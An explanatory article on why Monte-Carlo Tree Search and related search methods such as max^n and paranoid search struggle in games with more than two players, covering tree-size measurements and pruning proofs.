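# Why Monte-Carlo Tree Search struggles in games with more than two players

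## What Monte-Carlo Tree Search does and what a third player changes

Monte-Carlo Tree Search (MCTS) is a method computer programs use to choose moves in a game. The program plays many simulated games from the current position, records how each possible move fared, and spends a growing share of its simulations on the moves that do well. Rémi Coulom gave the method its name in 2006, when programs for the board game Go still played at a weak amateur level. Ten years later AlphaGo, which combined MCTS with neural networks, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

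Go has two players, but many other games have three or more, such as Chinese Checkers, a board race for two to six players, and the card game Hearts. These games pose two difficulties for MCTS that Go does not. Several opponents move between a player's turns, and no single rule describes how those opponents will choose their moves. Both difficulties arise even in the simplest kind of game, where every player sees the whole position, chance plays no part and players take turns.

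### Game trees, minimax and alpha-beta pruning

A game tree shows every sequence of moves that can follow from a given position. That position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position (a node), and a node where the game is over is a terminal node. The root player is the player for whom the program is currently choosing a move. A ply is one move by one player, and the branching factor, b, is the average number of legal moves in a position. A tree that runs d plies deep has about b^d positions at the bottom. For chess, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Multi-Player Games* (Nijssen, 2013) cites Claude Shannon's estimate of around 10^123, which is too many to search exhaustively.

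Programs therefore stop after a certain number of plies and apply an evaluation function, a hand-written or learned rule that estimates how good an unfinished position is. *Multi-Player Games* (Sturtevant, 2003) gives a simple example for chess that adds up each side's pieces, counting a queen as nine pawns, a rook as five and a bishop or knight as three, and subtracts one total from the other.

The minimax rule uses these estimates to choose a move. Suppose the root player can go left or right, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to left lead to positions worth 5 and 9 to the root player, and the replies to right lead to positions worth 1 and 3. The opponent picks the lower number each time, so left is worth 5, right is worth 1, and the root player goes left. The 9 doesn't affect the choice because the opponent will not allow it. In a deeper tree, the program works from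 the bottom up, taking the highest value at the root player's nodes and the lowest at the opponent's.

The program can reach the same answer with less work. After computing that left is worth 5, it turns to right and finds a reply worth 1. The opponent can now hold the root player to 1 or less on that side, so the remaining reply cannot affect the choice and the program skips it. This is called alpha-beta pruning, and in the example it saves one position out of four. In a large tree, if the program examines the best moves first, the number of positions it evaluates at the bottom falls from b^d to about b^(d/2), which lets it search twice as deep in the same time.

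All of this depends on a good evaluation function, and for some games nobody could write one by hand. Go was the notorious case.

### The four steps of Monte-Carlo Tree Search

MCTS avoids this problem by replacing the estimate with a playout, a simulated game from a position in the tree to the end, where the rules determine the winner. The program begins with little more than the root in memory and repeats four steps until it has used up its search budget, the time or number of playouts allowed for one move.

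In the first step, selection, the program starts at the root and moves down the stored tree, using a formula to choose a move at each node, until it reaches a node with an untried move. In the expansion step, it adds the position after that move to the tree as a new node. It then runs the playout from there, moving for all the players in turn. In the last step, backpropagation, it goes back up the path to the root and updates two figures at each node, the number of simulations that have passed through it and the total points they earned. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. When the budget runs out, the program plays the root move with the most visits or, in some versions, the one with the highest average score.

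Playout moves can be random, but a little knowledge of the game often helps. In *Multi-Player UCT*, Sturtevant tried the crude rule of always making the move that gains the most ground in Chinese Checkers. Playouts shrank from about 200 moves to about 80, and the program with the new rule won 81% of its games at an equal number of simulations. Such rules take time to compute, however, so a program with a time limit may complete fewer playouts.

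Most programs make their choices in the selection step with UCT, short for Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced the formula, which in its usual form reads:

v = x + C · √( ln(n_parent) / n_child )

The program computes v for every move at a node and follows the move with the highest value. Here x is the average result, between 0 and 1, of the simulations that went through the move, scored for the player whose turn it is. n_child is the number of those simulations, n_parent is the number that went through the node, and ln is the natural logarithm. The square root is a bonus for moves tried less often. It falls when the program tries the move and rises slowly when it tries another. C is a constant that weights the bonus against the average, and programmers usually tune it by trial and error.

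A tree that Nijssen draws as an illustration has 100 simulations at the root and three moves below it. Putting its figures into the formula with two values of C gives:

| Visits to the move | Average result x | v with C = 0.2 | v with C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.125 | 0.249 | 0.744 |
| 27 | 0.185 | 0.268 | 0.598 |
| 61 | 0.230 | 0.284 | 0.504 |

The program picks the move with the best record when C is 0.2, but when C is 1 it picks the move it has tried least, even though that move has the worst record of the three.

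The bonus comes from a problem about slot machines. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown average payouts and has to find the best one without wasting too many coins on the others. For a large class of payout patterns, any strategy's expected loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays. The UCB1 rule, which adds a bonus of this shape to each machine's average, keeps the loss within a constant factor of that minimum. Kocsis and Szepesvári treated every node of the tree as a separate row of machines, whose payouts drift because the program keeps changing its choices further down. They proved that, despite this drift, the chance of picking a wrong move at the root goes to zero as simulations accumulate in problems with a single decision-maker and a fixed horizon.

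In two-player games, UCT converges on the minimax choice. Kocsis and Szepesvári measured how fast it converges on artificial two-player games, using 200 random trees for each data point and 200 runs on each tree. UCT settled on the correct move after about as many bottom positions as alpha-beta needed, both in trees with two moves per position and a depth of 20 plies and in trees with eight moves per position and a depth of eight. That number grew roughly as b^(d/2), where b is the number of moves per position and d is the depth. UCT needed no evaluation function, though these trees were small enough for a program to search to the end.

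### Why one number is enough for two players

To run UCT on those trees, Kocsis and Szepesvári needed a value for the opponent's moves, so they took the root player's average and reversed its sign. This works because the games were zero-sum, which means the players' payoffs always add up to zero. If one player gets x, the other gets −x, so there is no need to record both.

The same holds when the payoffs add up to some other fixed total. *An Algorithmic Solution of N-Person Games* (Luckhardt and Irani, 1986) uses the example of a small version of Nim, with two piles of two tokens. Players take turns removing one or more tokens from a single pile, and whoever takes the last token loses. The possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the paper shortens to 1 and −1. The value of the game is −1 because the second player can always win. If the first player clears a pile, the second takes one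 token from the other pile. If the first player takes a single token, the second clears the untouched pile. Either way, the first player has to take the last token.

The single number also means that the opponent's motive doesn't matter. An opponent who wants the most for itself will maximise −x, which is the same as minimising x, so it will choose the same move as an opponent acting out of spite. By preparing for the worst case, a program can therefore correctly predict a competent opponent who is trying to win.

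Minimax also guarantees, as Sturtevant explains, that a player who follows it through the complete tree never ends up with less than the minimax value, whatever the opponent does, and may do better if the opponent makes a mistake. The guarantee is weaker in practice, because a program that stops early is working with estimates, and the opponent may judge positions differently. Minimax also doesn't set traps. The checkers program Chinook could face two moves that both led to a draw against perfect play, one obviously and the other in a way most people would miss, and minimax alone gave it no reason to prefer the harder one. Despite these modest defects, programs using minimax with alpha-beta pruning surpassed the best human players in chess, checkers and Othello.

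### What a third player changes

With three players, one number can no longer describe a result. Luckhardt and Irani instead use a list with one entry per player, here called a score vector. Minimax is the two-player special case, which Korf (1991) describes in *Multi-player alpha-beta pruning* as a search on pairs (x, −x) in which each player maximises its own entry.

Even when the total score is fixed, a three-player game is more complicated than a two-player one. If three players divide 19 points and the root player's share is known, the other two can still split the remainder in many ways, and each of them cares how. For an opponent, harming the root player and helping itself are therefore separate aims, and they can conflict.

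Sturtevant gives a deal of three-player Hearts, analysed as if all the cards lay face up, in which they do. Points in Hearts are penalties. Each heart is worth 1 point and the queen of spades 13, and whoever takes a trick gets the points in it. Players must follow suit if they can, and the highest card of the suit led takes the trick. Player 1 leads the queen of spades. Player 2 holds the ace and the two of spades, and Player 3's only spade is the king.

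If Player 2 plays the two, Player 3 has to take the queen with the king and then wins every remaining trick with high hearts, for penalties of (0, 0, 19). If Player 2 plays the ace instead, Player 2 takes the queen and can then lead a low club, which Player 1 has to win. Player 1 then holds only high clubs and diamonds and collects all six hearts, for penalties of (6, 13, 0). The ace is the most damaging reply for Player 1, but Player 2 takes thirteen points to inflict six. This choice could not exist in a two-player game with a fixed total, because anything that hurts one player helps the other by the same amount.

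An opponent's motives can also change during a game. Nijssen notes that when one player is far ahead, the others may work together against the leader, often only until the lead is gone. A player who can no longer win may also become a kingmaker, whose move decides who does. A kingmaker has nothing left to gain from either move, so we can't predict their choice by assuming self-interest.

MCTS needs only a small adjustment for a third player. Each playout now ends in a score vector, the program carries the whole vector back up the tree, and at each node it normally computes x from the entry of the player to move. The tree in the table above is a three-player tree. Its 100 simulations gave the players 20.5, 38 and 41.5 points, with each game worth one point and draws shared. The table shows Player 1's averages, but one ply further down the program compares moves by Player 2's average, and below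 that by Player 3's.

In the same tree, the extra opponent leaves fewer simulations for Player 1's next turn. Of the 100 simulations, 61 went to Player 1's most visited move, 36 of those to Player 2's most visited reply, and 17 of those to Player 3's most visited reply. Player 1 then moves again from a position that has had 17 simulations. Against a single opponent, that turn would have come one ply earlier, after 36. A search to a fixed depth likewise covers fewer of the root player's moves as players are added. Six plies include three of those moves in a two-player game, two in a three-player game, and one in a six-player game.

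More computing can make up for some of that, but it cannot settle what the opponents want, and a program has to assume something about this before it can assign a value to any position where an opponent is to move. Two assumptions have dominated the field. In max^n, which Luckhardt and Irani proposed, every player maximises their own entry in the score vector. In paranoid search, all the opponents act as one player whose only aim is to minimise the root player's score. *On Pruning Techniques for Multi-Player Games* (Sturtevant and Korf, 2000) discusses this as a reduction to a two-player game. In the Hearts deal, Player 2 plays the two of spades under max^n, so Player 1 loses nothing by leading the queen. Under paranoid search, Player 2 plays the ace, and Player 1 loses six points with the same lead.

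## Measurements of tree size as players are added

Each added player puts one more ply between a program's own turns, however the program predicts its opponents. How much that ply enlarges the search tree depends heavily on the game.

### Positions in one round

When N players take turns, the root player moves again after N plies, which make up one round. A program that searches every line of play up to that next turn has to examine about b^N positions, where b is the branching factor. With 30 legal moves in every position, that is 900 positions for two players, 27,000 for three, 810,000 for four and 729 million for six.

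With N players, the program needs to search N + 1 plies to compare the moves the root player could make on their next turn after the root move. That is three plies with two players and seven with six.

### Games where everyone moves at once

In games where players move simultaneously, a joint move is one combination of all the players' choices. If N players have b moves each, there are b^N joint moves. A full round of a turn-taking game leads to the same number of positions, but in a simultaneous game they are all one step away, so even the shallowest search has to deal with them.

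Pommerman, a research game modelled on the video game Bomberman, is a common example. Four players walk around a grid and try to blow one another up. At every step, each player moves in one of four directions, stays put or places a bomb, which explodes ten steps later (*Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). With six actions each, the four players have 6^4, or 1,296, possible joint moves per step. Weil, Czech and colleagues (2023), in *Know your Enemy*, calculate that a program would have to examine about 1.3 × 10^31 positions to follow every line until a newly placed bomb explodes. The program has 100 milliseconds to choose each move. *Real-time tree search with pessimistic scenarios* (2019) names this time limit as the main obstacle to using MCTS, which would otherwise be a reasonable choice for Pommerman.

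The extra players only partly explain the size of the tree. The bomb takes ten steps to explode, so even a game with two players would produce 6^20, or about 4 × 10^15, positions in that time.

The board game Diplomacy is far larger. Seven players command armies and fleets, and everyone's orders take effect together. On the first turn there are 22 units with about ten legal orders each, and *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) puts the number of joint moves at 10^22.3, or about 1,500 sets of orders for a typical player, raised to the seventh power. The largest turn in its sample of human games had 10^64.3 joint moves. Multiplying the number of joint moves on every turn of a game gives an estimate for the whole tree, and *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) cites a median of about 10^896.8. Diplomacy is this large because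 it has seven players and because each player's move combines several orders.

### Four board games

For turn-taking games, the fullest measurements come from Nijssen, who studied four of them:

- In Chinese Checkers, players race their pieces to the opposite corner of a star-shaped board by stepping or jumping. Nijssen used a small board with 73 fields and six pieces per player.
- In Focus, players move stacks of pieces, each stack belonging to the owner of its top piece, and capture the bottom pieces of any stack that grows taller than five.
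- Rolit is a version of Othello for up to four players, who place pieces on a board and take over opposing pieces that lie in a line between two of their own.
- In Blokus, four players fit tiles onto a board of 20 by 20 squares, and tiles of the same colour may touch only at the corners.

Nijssen measured the average number of legal moves and the average game length in Chinese Checkers, Focus and Blokus by having MCTS programs play 1,500 games of each version against themselves. Rolit always lasts 60 plies, and its average of 8.5 legal moves comes from earlier work by Saito and Winands. The turns per player and the positions in one round below follow from these averages.

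| Game | Players | Legal moves (b) | Plies per game (d) | Turns per player | Lines of play (b^d) | Positions in one round (b^N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Checkers | 2 | 29.3 | 57.1 | 28.6 | 5.7 × 10^83 | 858 |
| Chinese Checkers | 3 | 30.3 | 81.6 | 27.2 | 7.7 × 10^120 | 27,800 |
| Chinese Checkers | 4 | 27.7 | 134.1 | 33.5 | 2.7 × 10^193 | 589,000 |
| Chinese Checkers | 6 | 23.5 | 228.5 | 38.1 | 2.0 × 10^313 | 168 million |
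| Focus | 2 | 66.4 | 38.5 | 19.3 | 1.4 × 10^70 | 4,410 |
| Focus | 3 | 43.0 | 57.6 | 19.2 | 1.2 × 10^94 | 79,500 |
| Focus | 4 | 39.8 | 72.1 | 18.0 | 2.3 × 10^115 | 2.5 million |
| Rolit | 2 | 8.5 | 60 | 30 | 5.8 × 10^55 | 72 |
| Rolit | 3 | 8.5 | 60 | 20 | 5.8 × 10^55 | 614 |
| Rolit | 4 | 8.5 | 60 | 15 | 5.8 × 10^55 | 5,220 |
| Blokus | 4 | 139.1 | 73.1 | 18.3 | 4.8 × 10^156 | 374 million |

The entry for two-player Focus differs from Nijssen's own table, which gives 1.88 × 10^101 lines and so would make the two-player tree larger than the three-player one. But the average number of moves available per turn, 66.4, raised to the power of the average game length, 38.5, is about 10^70. Nijssen also writes that a three-player game lasts about 50% longer than a two-player game, which matches the averages, so the error is probably in the calculated power.

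In Chinese Checkers, the number of legal moves falls by a fifth as the number of players rises from two to six, because the board fills up and the pieces block one another. The tree still grows because the game becomes four times as long. About two thirds of the extra plies occur because more players take turns. The rest come from crowding, which raises the number of turns each player needs from 29 to 38.

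Focus also offers fewer moves with more players, but in this case it is because each player starts with fewer pieces, 13 instead of the 18 in the two-player game. Each player takes about the same number of turns however many are playing, so games get longer almost entirely because there are more players.

Unlike in the other games, adding players to Rolit doesn't change the size of the whole tree, and the players always share the same 60 plies. One round still grows from 72 positions to 5,220. For a program choosing a move, the size of a round matters more than the size of the whole tree, which it could never search anyway.

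The only figure for Blokus is for four players, so it can't show what happens as players are added. Blokus has 139 moves per position because the board is large and each player starts with 21 differently shaped tiles. Even a two-player game with that many moves per position would have about 19,000 positions after one round.

These totals are rough. Raising an average to a power overstates the size of the tree when the number of moves varies during a game. If a game offers 2 moves on one ply and 10 on the next, it has 20 lines of play, but the average is 6 and 6² is 36. The total for Blokus is probably the most overstated, since a player can have more than 500 moves in the middle of the game. Game lengths also depend on how the players choose their moves. In Sturtevant's Chinese Checkers playouts, players who headed for the far corner finished much sooner than players who moved at random.

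The totals also count the same position each time a different sequence of moves leads to it. Six-player Chinese Checkers has at most 2.3 × 10^45 distinct arrangements of the pieces, against 1.7 × 10^16 with two players. A program that recognises repeated positions can therefore save much work in a deep search, but almost none within the first round, where each player moves only once and different moves leave different boards.

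### Where the growth comes from

In Nijssen's measurements, the number of moves per position mostly stays level or falls as players are added. The extra search work comes from the opponents' moves between a player's own turns and, in Chinese Checkers and Focus, from longer games. Cohen-Solal (2026), in *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games*, writes that the combinatorial explosion is "even more severe" in multi-player games, and Weil and colleagues write that the tree explodes when a program has to consider combinations of several players' moves. These descriptions are right for a round or a joint move, but they don't mean that each player has more moves to choose from.

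*Visualising Multiplayer Game Spaces* (Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, 2021) reports similar evidence from newer games. It compares eight published tabletop games, including Uno and Dominion, with two, three and four players, using 16 statistics such as the average number of available moves and the number of decisions in a game. The statistics came from 1,000 games for each number of players and each of three kinds of computer player. Versions of the same game had similar statistics, but versions with the same number of players were no more alike than chance would predict (p = 0.83).

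The 16 statistics also cover hidden information and scoring, so this test doesn't isolate the number of moves. It does suggest that a game's rules shape its tree more than the number of players does. But Goodman and colleagues found that the best MCTS settings still depended on the number of players in five of the eight games, and tended to use shorter playouts when there were more than two players.

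### Playouts per position

The number of positions one round ahead matters because a program can run only a limited number of playouts per move. In five seconds on a 2.2 GHz processor, Nijssen's standard MCTS program completed a median of 22,693 playouts per move in three-player Chinese Checkers, 18,513 with four players and 14,948 with six. At those rates, running one playout from every position one round ahead would take about 6 seconds with three players, under 3 minutes with four and nearly 16 hours with six.

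Slower playouts explain very little of this. Going from three players to six cuts the number of playouts by a third, but multiplies the positions in a round by about 6,000. If the program searched all moves evenly for its five seconds, it would cover about three plies in all three versions, which is a full round with three players but half a round with six.

Nijssen measured the depth reached by max^n search, which goes to a fixed depth and uses an evaluation function instead of playouts. In five seconds it reached an average of 4.15 plies with three players, 4.07 with four and 4.13 with six. The root player's second move is on the fourth, fifth and seventh ply respectively, so the search usually reached that move with three players but not with four or six. In the six-player game, searching one ply deeper takes 23.5 times as much computation, so even a computer ten times as fast would not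 complete the extra ply in the same time.

The other games differ widely. In four-player Rolit, five seconds allowed about six playouts for each position one round ahead, while in Blokus there were about 54,000 such positions for each playout.

The number of playouts can stay the same or even rise as players are added. In Focus and Rolit, it was about the same with three players as with four. After switching to random playouts in Chinese Checkers, Nijssen measured 1,709 playouts in one second with three players and 6,470 with six. The game ends as soon as one player's target corner is full, and random moves fill one sooner when more pieces and corners are in play.

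*Opponent-Pruning Paranoid Search* (Baier and Kaisers, 2020) tested how much a program loses by stopping short of its own next turn. The programs played four-player Chinese Checkers, using a search that treats the opponents as allies but lets only one of them choose freely in each round. Programs searching to different depths played at least 500 games per pairing. Searching three plies instead of two won 51.6% of games, and four instead of three won 48.0%, so the added opponent moves made almost no difference. Searching five plies, which includes the root player's next move, won 89.3% of games against four. The six-ply program lost 59.9% of its games to the five-ply version.

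Part of this pattern may come from the assumption that the opponents are allied. If a program predicts the opponents badly, searching another of their moves adds little. Baier and Kaisers accept this in *Guiding Multiplayer MCTS by Focusing on Yourself*, but also argue that in multiplayer games a player's plan usually survives most of the opponents' moves, because not every opponent can interfere on every turn. If so, a program loses more by not searching its own next move than by skipping some of the opponents' replies before it.

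### What selective search saves

MCTS favours moves that have done well, so it can look far beyond three plies along a few lines. In Nijssen's illustrative tree of 100 simulations, the most visited move at each ply received roughly half of the visits to the position above it. If that share held throughout a real search, the most visited line would keep an eighth of the playouts after one round with three players and a sixty-fourth with six. Based on the five-second totals, about 2,800 playouts would reach the root player's next turn in the three-player game and 230 in the six-player game.

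This is much better than less than one playout per position, but the number still shrinks with every added player. In the six-player game, Nijssen's program completed 623 playouts in a quarter of a second. On the same assumption, about ten of them would reach the root player's next turn, where there are more than twenty legal moves to compare. These playouts also cover only one sequence of replies from the five opponents. If any opponent replies differently, the program may have very little information about the resulting position.

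A program can be even more selective by examining only the k most promising moves for each opponent. One round then has b · k^(N−1) positions. In six-player Chinese Checkers, allowing five moves per opponent reduces the 168 million positions to about 73,000, still more than the program can visit in five seconds. Allowing three reduces them to about 5,700, which the program can visit in that time. However, as Cohen-Solal notes, the program may discard the best move, and someone has to tune k. Progressive widening reduces the risk of discarding the best move by starting with a few moves and adding more as a position receives more visits.

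When k is at least two, every added opponent multiplies the work. The growth stops only at k = 1, where the program treats each opponent's reply as already known.

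## Proofs about max^n search

A program can treat an opponent's reply as known only if it has a rule for predicting that reply. Under the max^n rule, the program predicts that every player will make the move that is best for themselves, but it has to search the opponents' moves to find that move. With three or more players, this prediction is less reliable than the minimax prediction is with two, and the program can skip much less of the tree.

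### The rule and the equilibrium it finds

Like minimax, max^n works from the bottom of the tree upwards, but with score vectors instead of single numbers. At a position where Player 2 is to move, the program looks at the vectors of the positions that can follow and copies up the one with the highest second entry. It does the same for the other players, using their own entries, until it reaches the root.

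Luckhardt and Irani proved that if max^n searches the whole tree, the moves it selects form an equilibrium, so no player can gain by changing only their own moves. If Player 2 changes some moves while everyone else keeps to theirs, the last changed move in the new line of play gains nothing, because max^n had already compared the options at that position and chosen the best one for Player 2. Player 2 can therefore undo that change without loss. The same argument then applies to the last change that remains, until none are left, so Player 2 could not have gained from the changes.

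The theorem covers games in which every player sees the whole position and chance plays no part. If the program stops searching before the end of the game, it finds an equilibrium based on its estimates of the positions where it stopped, which may not be an equilibrium of the game.

In a two-player game with a fixed total payoff, all equilibria have the same value, and following any of them gives a player the minimax guarantee. Sturtevant and Bowling (2006), in *Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents*, point out that with more players, equilibria can have different values, and a player who follows one has no such guarantee if the other players follow a different one.

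### Ties and kingmakers

Nijssen gives an example in which the players share 10 points. Player 1 chooses between moves A, B and C, and Player 2 then replies.

| Player 1's move | Score vectors after Player 2's replies | Player 2's choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2, 7) or (5, 3, 2) | (5, 3, 2) |
| B | (3, 4, 3) or (6, 4, 0) | Either, since both give Player 2 four points |
| C | (1, 6, 3) or others not yet examined | A reply worth at least 6 to Player 2 |

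Move C can't give Player 1 more than 4 points, because Player 2 will take at least 6 of the 10. The choice between A and B depends on how Player 2 breaks the tie between its replies to B. If Player 2 would choose (3, 4, 3), Player 1 plays A and the root value is (5, 3, 2). If Player 2 would choose (6, 4, 0), Player 1 plays B and that becomes the root value.

Both outcomes are equilibria, but the players can end up at neither. If Player 1 plays B hoping for 6 points and Player 2 replies with the move that leads to (3, 4, 3), Player 1 gets 3 points, less than in either equilibrium.

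This can't happen in a two-player game with a fixed total, because two replies that are equally good for one player are equally good for the other. Luckhardt and Irani noticed that ties could occur, but wrote that "it does not matter which move is selected" because every choice leads to an equilibrium. Every choice does lead to an equilibrium, but the choice can matter a great deal to the other players.

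Sturtevant proved that the resulting error has no general limit. Suppose Player 1 has two moves, and after each of them Player 2 is indifferent between two replies. After the first move, the replies give Player 1 either 0 or 5 points. After the second, they give Player 1 either 0 or 100. Depending on how Player 2 breaks the ties, the game is worth 0, 5 or 100 to Player 1. A program that chooses the second move for the 100 points may get 0, and the same is true if 100 is replaced with any larger number. In a game with a limited range of scores, the error can be as large as that range.

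He also gives an example from the end of a hand of Hearts, again with all the cards face up. Player 1 holds the ace of spades and the three of clubs, Player 2 the king and queen of spades, and Player 3 the eight and five of clubs. If Player 1 leads the ace, Player 2 can play the queen, which gives Player 1 thirteen penalty points, or play the king and save the queen for the next trick. In that trick Player 1 leads the three of clubs and Player 3 has to take the queen. Player 2 gets no points either way. Player 1 could avoid the risk by leading the three of clubs, because Player 3 then takes both tricks whatever Player 2 does. But if the program breaks ties by choosing the first move it examines, and it examines the king first, it gives both leads the same value.

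A kingmaker faces the extreme case of such a tie. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the kingmaker's own entry is 0 whatever they play. If one move makes Player 1 win and another makes Player 2 win, the value for Player 1 is 1 or 0 depending on the order in which the program lists the moves.

Human players also disagree about what a kingmaker should do. According to Film Stories' *The subtleties of kingmaking*, some think a losing player should keep attacking the leader, even if that means coming last, while others would try for second place. Either habit could break the tie, but a vector that only records who won can't represent it.

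As a precaution, programs often assume that an indifferent opponent will choose whatever is worst for the root player. In Nijssen's example, the program then plays A and gets 5 points, and in the Hearts example it leads the three of clubs. Sturtevant found this rule effective, but warned that explicit tie-breaking rules interfere with pruning. He suggested examining moves in the order opponents are likely to prefer them and resolving ties in favour of the first. In Hearts, the program would consider the queen of spades first if the trick already contained a higher spade, and last otherwise. Later variants of max^n keep all the tied vectors (soft-max^n) or weigh several opponent models (prob-max^n).

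A more finely graded evaluation function produces fewer ties, but not necessarily better predictions. If it rated Player 2's second reply to B at (5.9, 4.1, 0) instead of (6, 4, 0), max^n would predict that reply without indicating how close the choice was. Few evaluation functions are accurate enough to justify choosing between 4 and 4.1.

### Shallow pruning

Alpha-beta pruning works because whatever one player gains, the other loses. With three players, a good reply for Player 2 might come at Player 3's expense, so Player 1 can't infer anything about their own score from that reply alone. Luckhardt and Irani concluded that a program using max^n could not skip whole branches, so they tried to compute fewer entries in the score vectors. In a three-player game of Nim, their method computed 24 entries instead of 39. This rarely helps in practice, because computing a whole vector usually takes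 little more work than computing one entry.

Korf showed that a program can skip branches if it is given the lowest score a player can have and the highest total all players can have together. In Nijssen's example, no score is below 0 and the total is 10. The program first finds that Player 1 can get 5 points by playing A. It then examines C and finds the reply (1, 6, 3), which guarantees Player 2 at least 6 points and leaves at most 4 for Player 1. Player 1 will therefore never play C, so the program can skip Player 2's other replies.

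If Player 1 already has a move worth x and Player 2 finds a reply worth y to a different move, the program can skip the remaining replies to that move when x + y is at least the maximum total. This is called shallow pruning because it compares players on consecutive plies.

In the best case, the program evaluates the first move at a position fully, and then needs only one reply to each of the other b − 1 moves before it can reject them. If F(d) is the number of bottom positions it has to evaluate in a tree d plies deep, then:

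F(d) = F(d − 1) + (b − 1) · F(d − 2)

As the tree gets deeper, each extra ply multiplies the work by (1 + √(4b − 3)) / 2, where b is the number of legal moves. This effective branching factor is about 5.9 for 30 legal moves, so a search six plies deep would need about 106,000 positions instead of 729 million. The formula does not depend on the number of players, and for large b it approaches √b, the same as for alpha-beta pruning.

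However, Korf also found that in the average case the effective branching factor stays at b. He studied trees in which the bottom positions have random score vectors with a fixed total. In two-player trees with random values, the values become more predictable towards the top, and Korf's experiments suggested that the same is true of max^n. Suppose the values settle near (4, 3, 3). No two players then have more than 7 of the 10 points between them, so the condition for pruning is never met. The program can still skip some positions near the bottom, but it saves almost nothing higher up, where the branches are largest. In Korf's tests, the effective branching factor was very close to b even in small trees.

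The average-case result isn't fully proved, because Korf conjectured from experiments that max^n values converge. His random trees also ignore that neighbouring positions in a real game tend to have similar values. But the main obstacle to pruning doesn't depend on randomness, because shallow pruning requires two players to account for the whole total score, leaving nothing for the others.

Sturtevant showed how extreme the scores must be for the best case to occur. Take a maximum total of 9 and a root value of (3, 3, 3). To prune another branch, the program needs a reply worth at least 6 to Player 2, such as (2, 6, 1). Pruning below that, where Player 3 has 1 point, requires 8 points for Player 1, as in (8, 0, 1). The next cutoff requires all 9 points for Player 3, and the one after that all 9 for Player 2. These scores cannot all occur in a complete search of a game such as Spades, where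 players compete to take tricks, because whoever holds the highest trump always takes at least one trick and so nobody else can take them all.

In Hearts, shallow pruning doesn't work at all if the evaluation function counts the points taken. The penalties in a hand add up to 26. With three players, subtracting each player's penalties from 26 gives scores to be maximised, which total 52 and are at most 26 each. Shallow pruning requires two players' scores to reach 52, which happens only if both have the maximum, and a player who has found a move worth the maximum can stop searching anyway.

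### Why deep pruning fails

In a two-player game, alpha-beta can also use a result from near the root to skip positions many plies below. Korf proved that this deep pruning can give the wrong answer with three players. In his example, the three players' scores always add up to 9, and Player 1 already has a move worth (5, 2, 2). Player 1 is considering a second move, to which Player 2 has two replies. One leads directly to (6, 1, 2). The other passes the turn to Player 3, who has a move worth (2, 2, 5) and one more move that the program hasn't examined.

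Player 3 can get at least 5 points there, so at most 4 are left for Player 1, who already has a move worth 5. It looks as though the program can skip Player 3's last move. But the value of that move decides what happens higher up:

| Player 3's last move | Player 3 chooses | Player 2 chooses | Player 1 chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 4) | (2, 2, 5) | (2, 2, 5) | (5, 2, 2) |
| (3, 0, 6) | (3, 0, 6) | (6, 1, 2) | (6, 1, 2) |

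In the second case, Player 3's last move is so bad for Player 2 that Player 2 chooses the other reply, which gives Player 1 six points. The skipped move's outcome could never become the root's value, but it could still change the root's value by changing Player 2's decision.

Korf also proved that shallow pruning is the best possible method among algorithms that examine positions in a fixed order, never return to a branch they have skipped and always find the correct max^n value. Any such algorithm must evaluate every bottom position that shallow pruning evaluates. To do better, a program needs more information about the game or has to return to branches it skipped.

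In some card games, a player can't lose a trick once they have taken it, so the tricks taken so far give every player a minimum score. Suppose the scores total 10, Player 1 has a move worth 6, and Player 2 has a reply to another move that gives Player 2 a score of 3. Shallow pruning fails because 6 + 3 is less than 10. But if Player 3 has already taken 2 tricks, Player 1 can get at most 5 from the second move, which is less than 6, so the program can skip Player 2's other replies.

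### Last-branch and speculative pruning

*Last-Branch and Speculative Pruning Algorithms for Maxn* (Sturtevant, 2003) gives a way to compare all the players' scores without relying on tricks already taken. Suppose the total is again 10 and Player 1 has a move worth (5, 4, 1). If Player 1 chooses a different move, Player 2 has a reply worth (3, 3, 4). If Player 2 chooses a different reply, Player 3 has a move worth (3, 5, 2). The best scores found so far for Players 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 5, 3 and 2, which add up to 10.

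The scores from Player 3's remaining moves can no longer become the value of the root. Each player would have to prefer those scores to what they already have, so Players 1, 2 and 3 would need more than 5, 3 and 2 points, which is more than 10 in total. But as Korf's example showed, the program also has to make sure that these moves can't change Player 2's decision in a way that matters to Player 1.

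Last-branch pruning does this by waiting until Player 2 has no other replies left to examine. Player 2 can either keep (3, 3, 4), which gives Player 1 only 3 points, or choose the reply that passes the turn to Player 3. Player 2 would choose that reply only if it gave them more than 3 points, and Player 3 will get at least 2, so less than 5 would remain for Player 1. Player 1 prefers the first move in both cases, so the program can safely skip the rest of Player 3's moves.

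Speculative pruning skips these moves before searching Player 2's other replies, and goes back to them if necessary. Suppose Player 2 has another reply worth (4, 4, 2). Player 1 still prefers the 5 points from the first move, so the skipped moves don't matter. But if the other reply is worth (6, 4, 0), it is better for both Player 1 and Player 2 than their best results so far. Whether Player 2 will choose it depends on what Player 3 would do in the skipped part of the tree, so the program has to go back and search that part.

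These methods don't contradict Korf's theorem, because speculative pruning returns to branches it has skipped, and last-branch pruning uses the knowledge that Player 2 has no more replies, which the theorem doesn't cover. Sturtevant also found positions that neither method skips but a program could safely ignore, so better methods are possible.

With N players, the best-case effective branching factor of speculative pruning approaches b^((N−1)/N) as b grows. This is higher than the √b of shallow pruning but much easier to achieve. Shallow pruning needs extreme scores, whereas speculative pruning only needs the program to examine good moves first in a game where the players' scores have a fixed total.

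For three players, the exact effective branching factor is the positive solution of:

x³ − x² − (b − 1)x − (b − 1)² = 0

With 30 legal moves this is about 10.8, and the corresponding equation for six players gives about 19.6. Searching one round then takes about 1,300 positions instead of 27,000 with three players, and 57 million instead of 729 million with six. Even with perfect move ordering, the six-player search remains very large because, in the limiting formula, the b^N positions in a round of N plies are reduced only to roughly b^(N−1). This saves about as much as removing one player's choices from the round.

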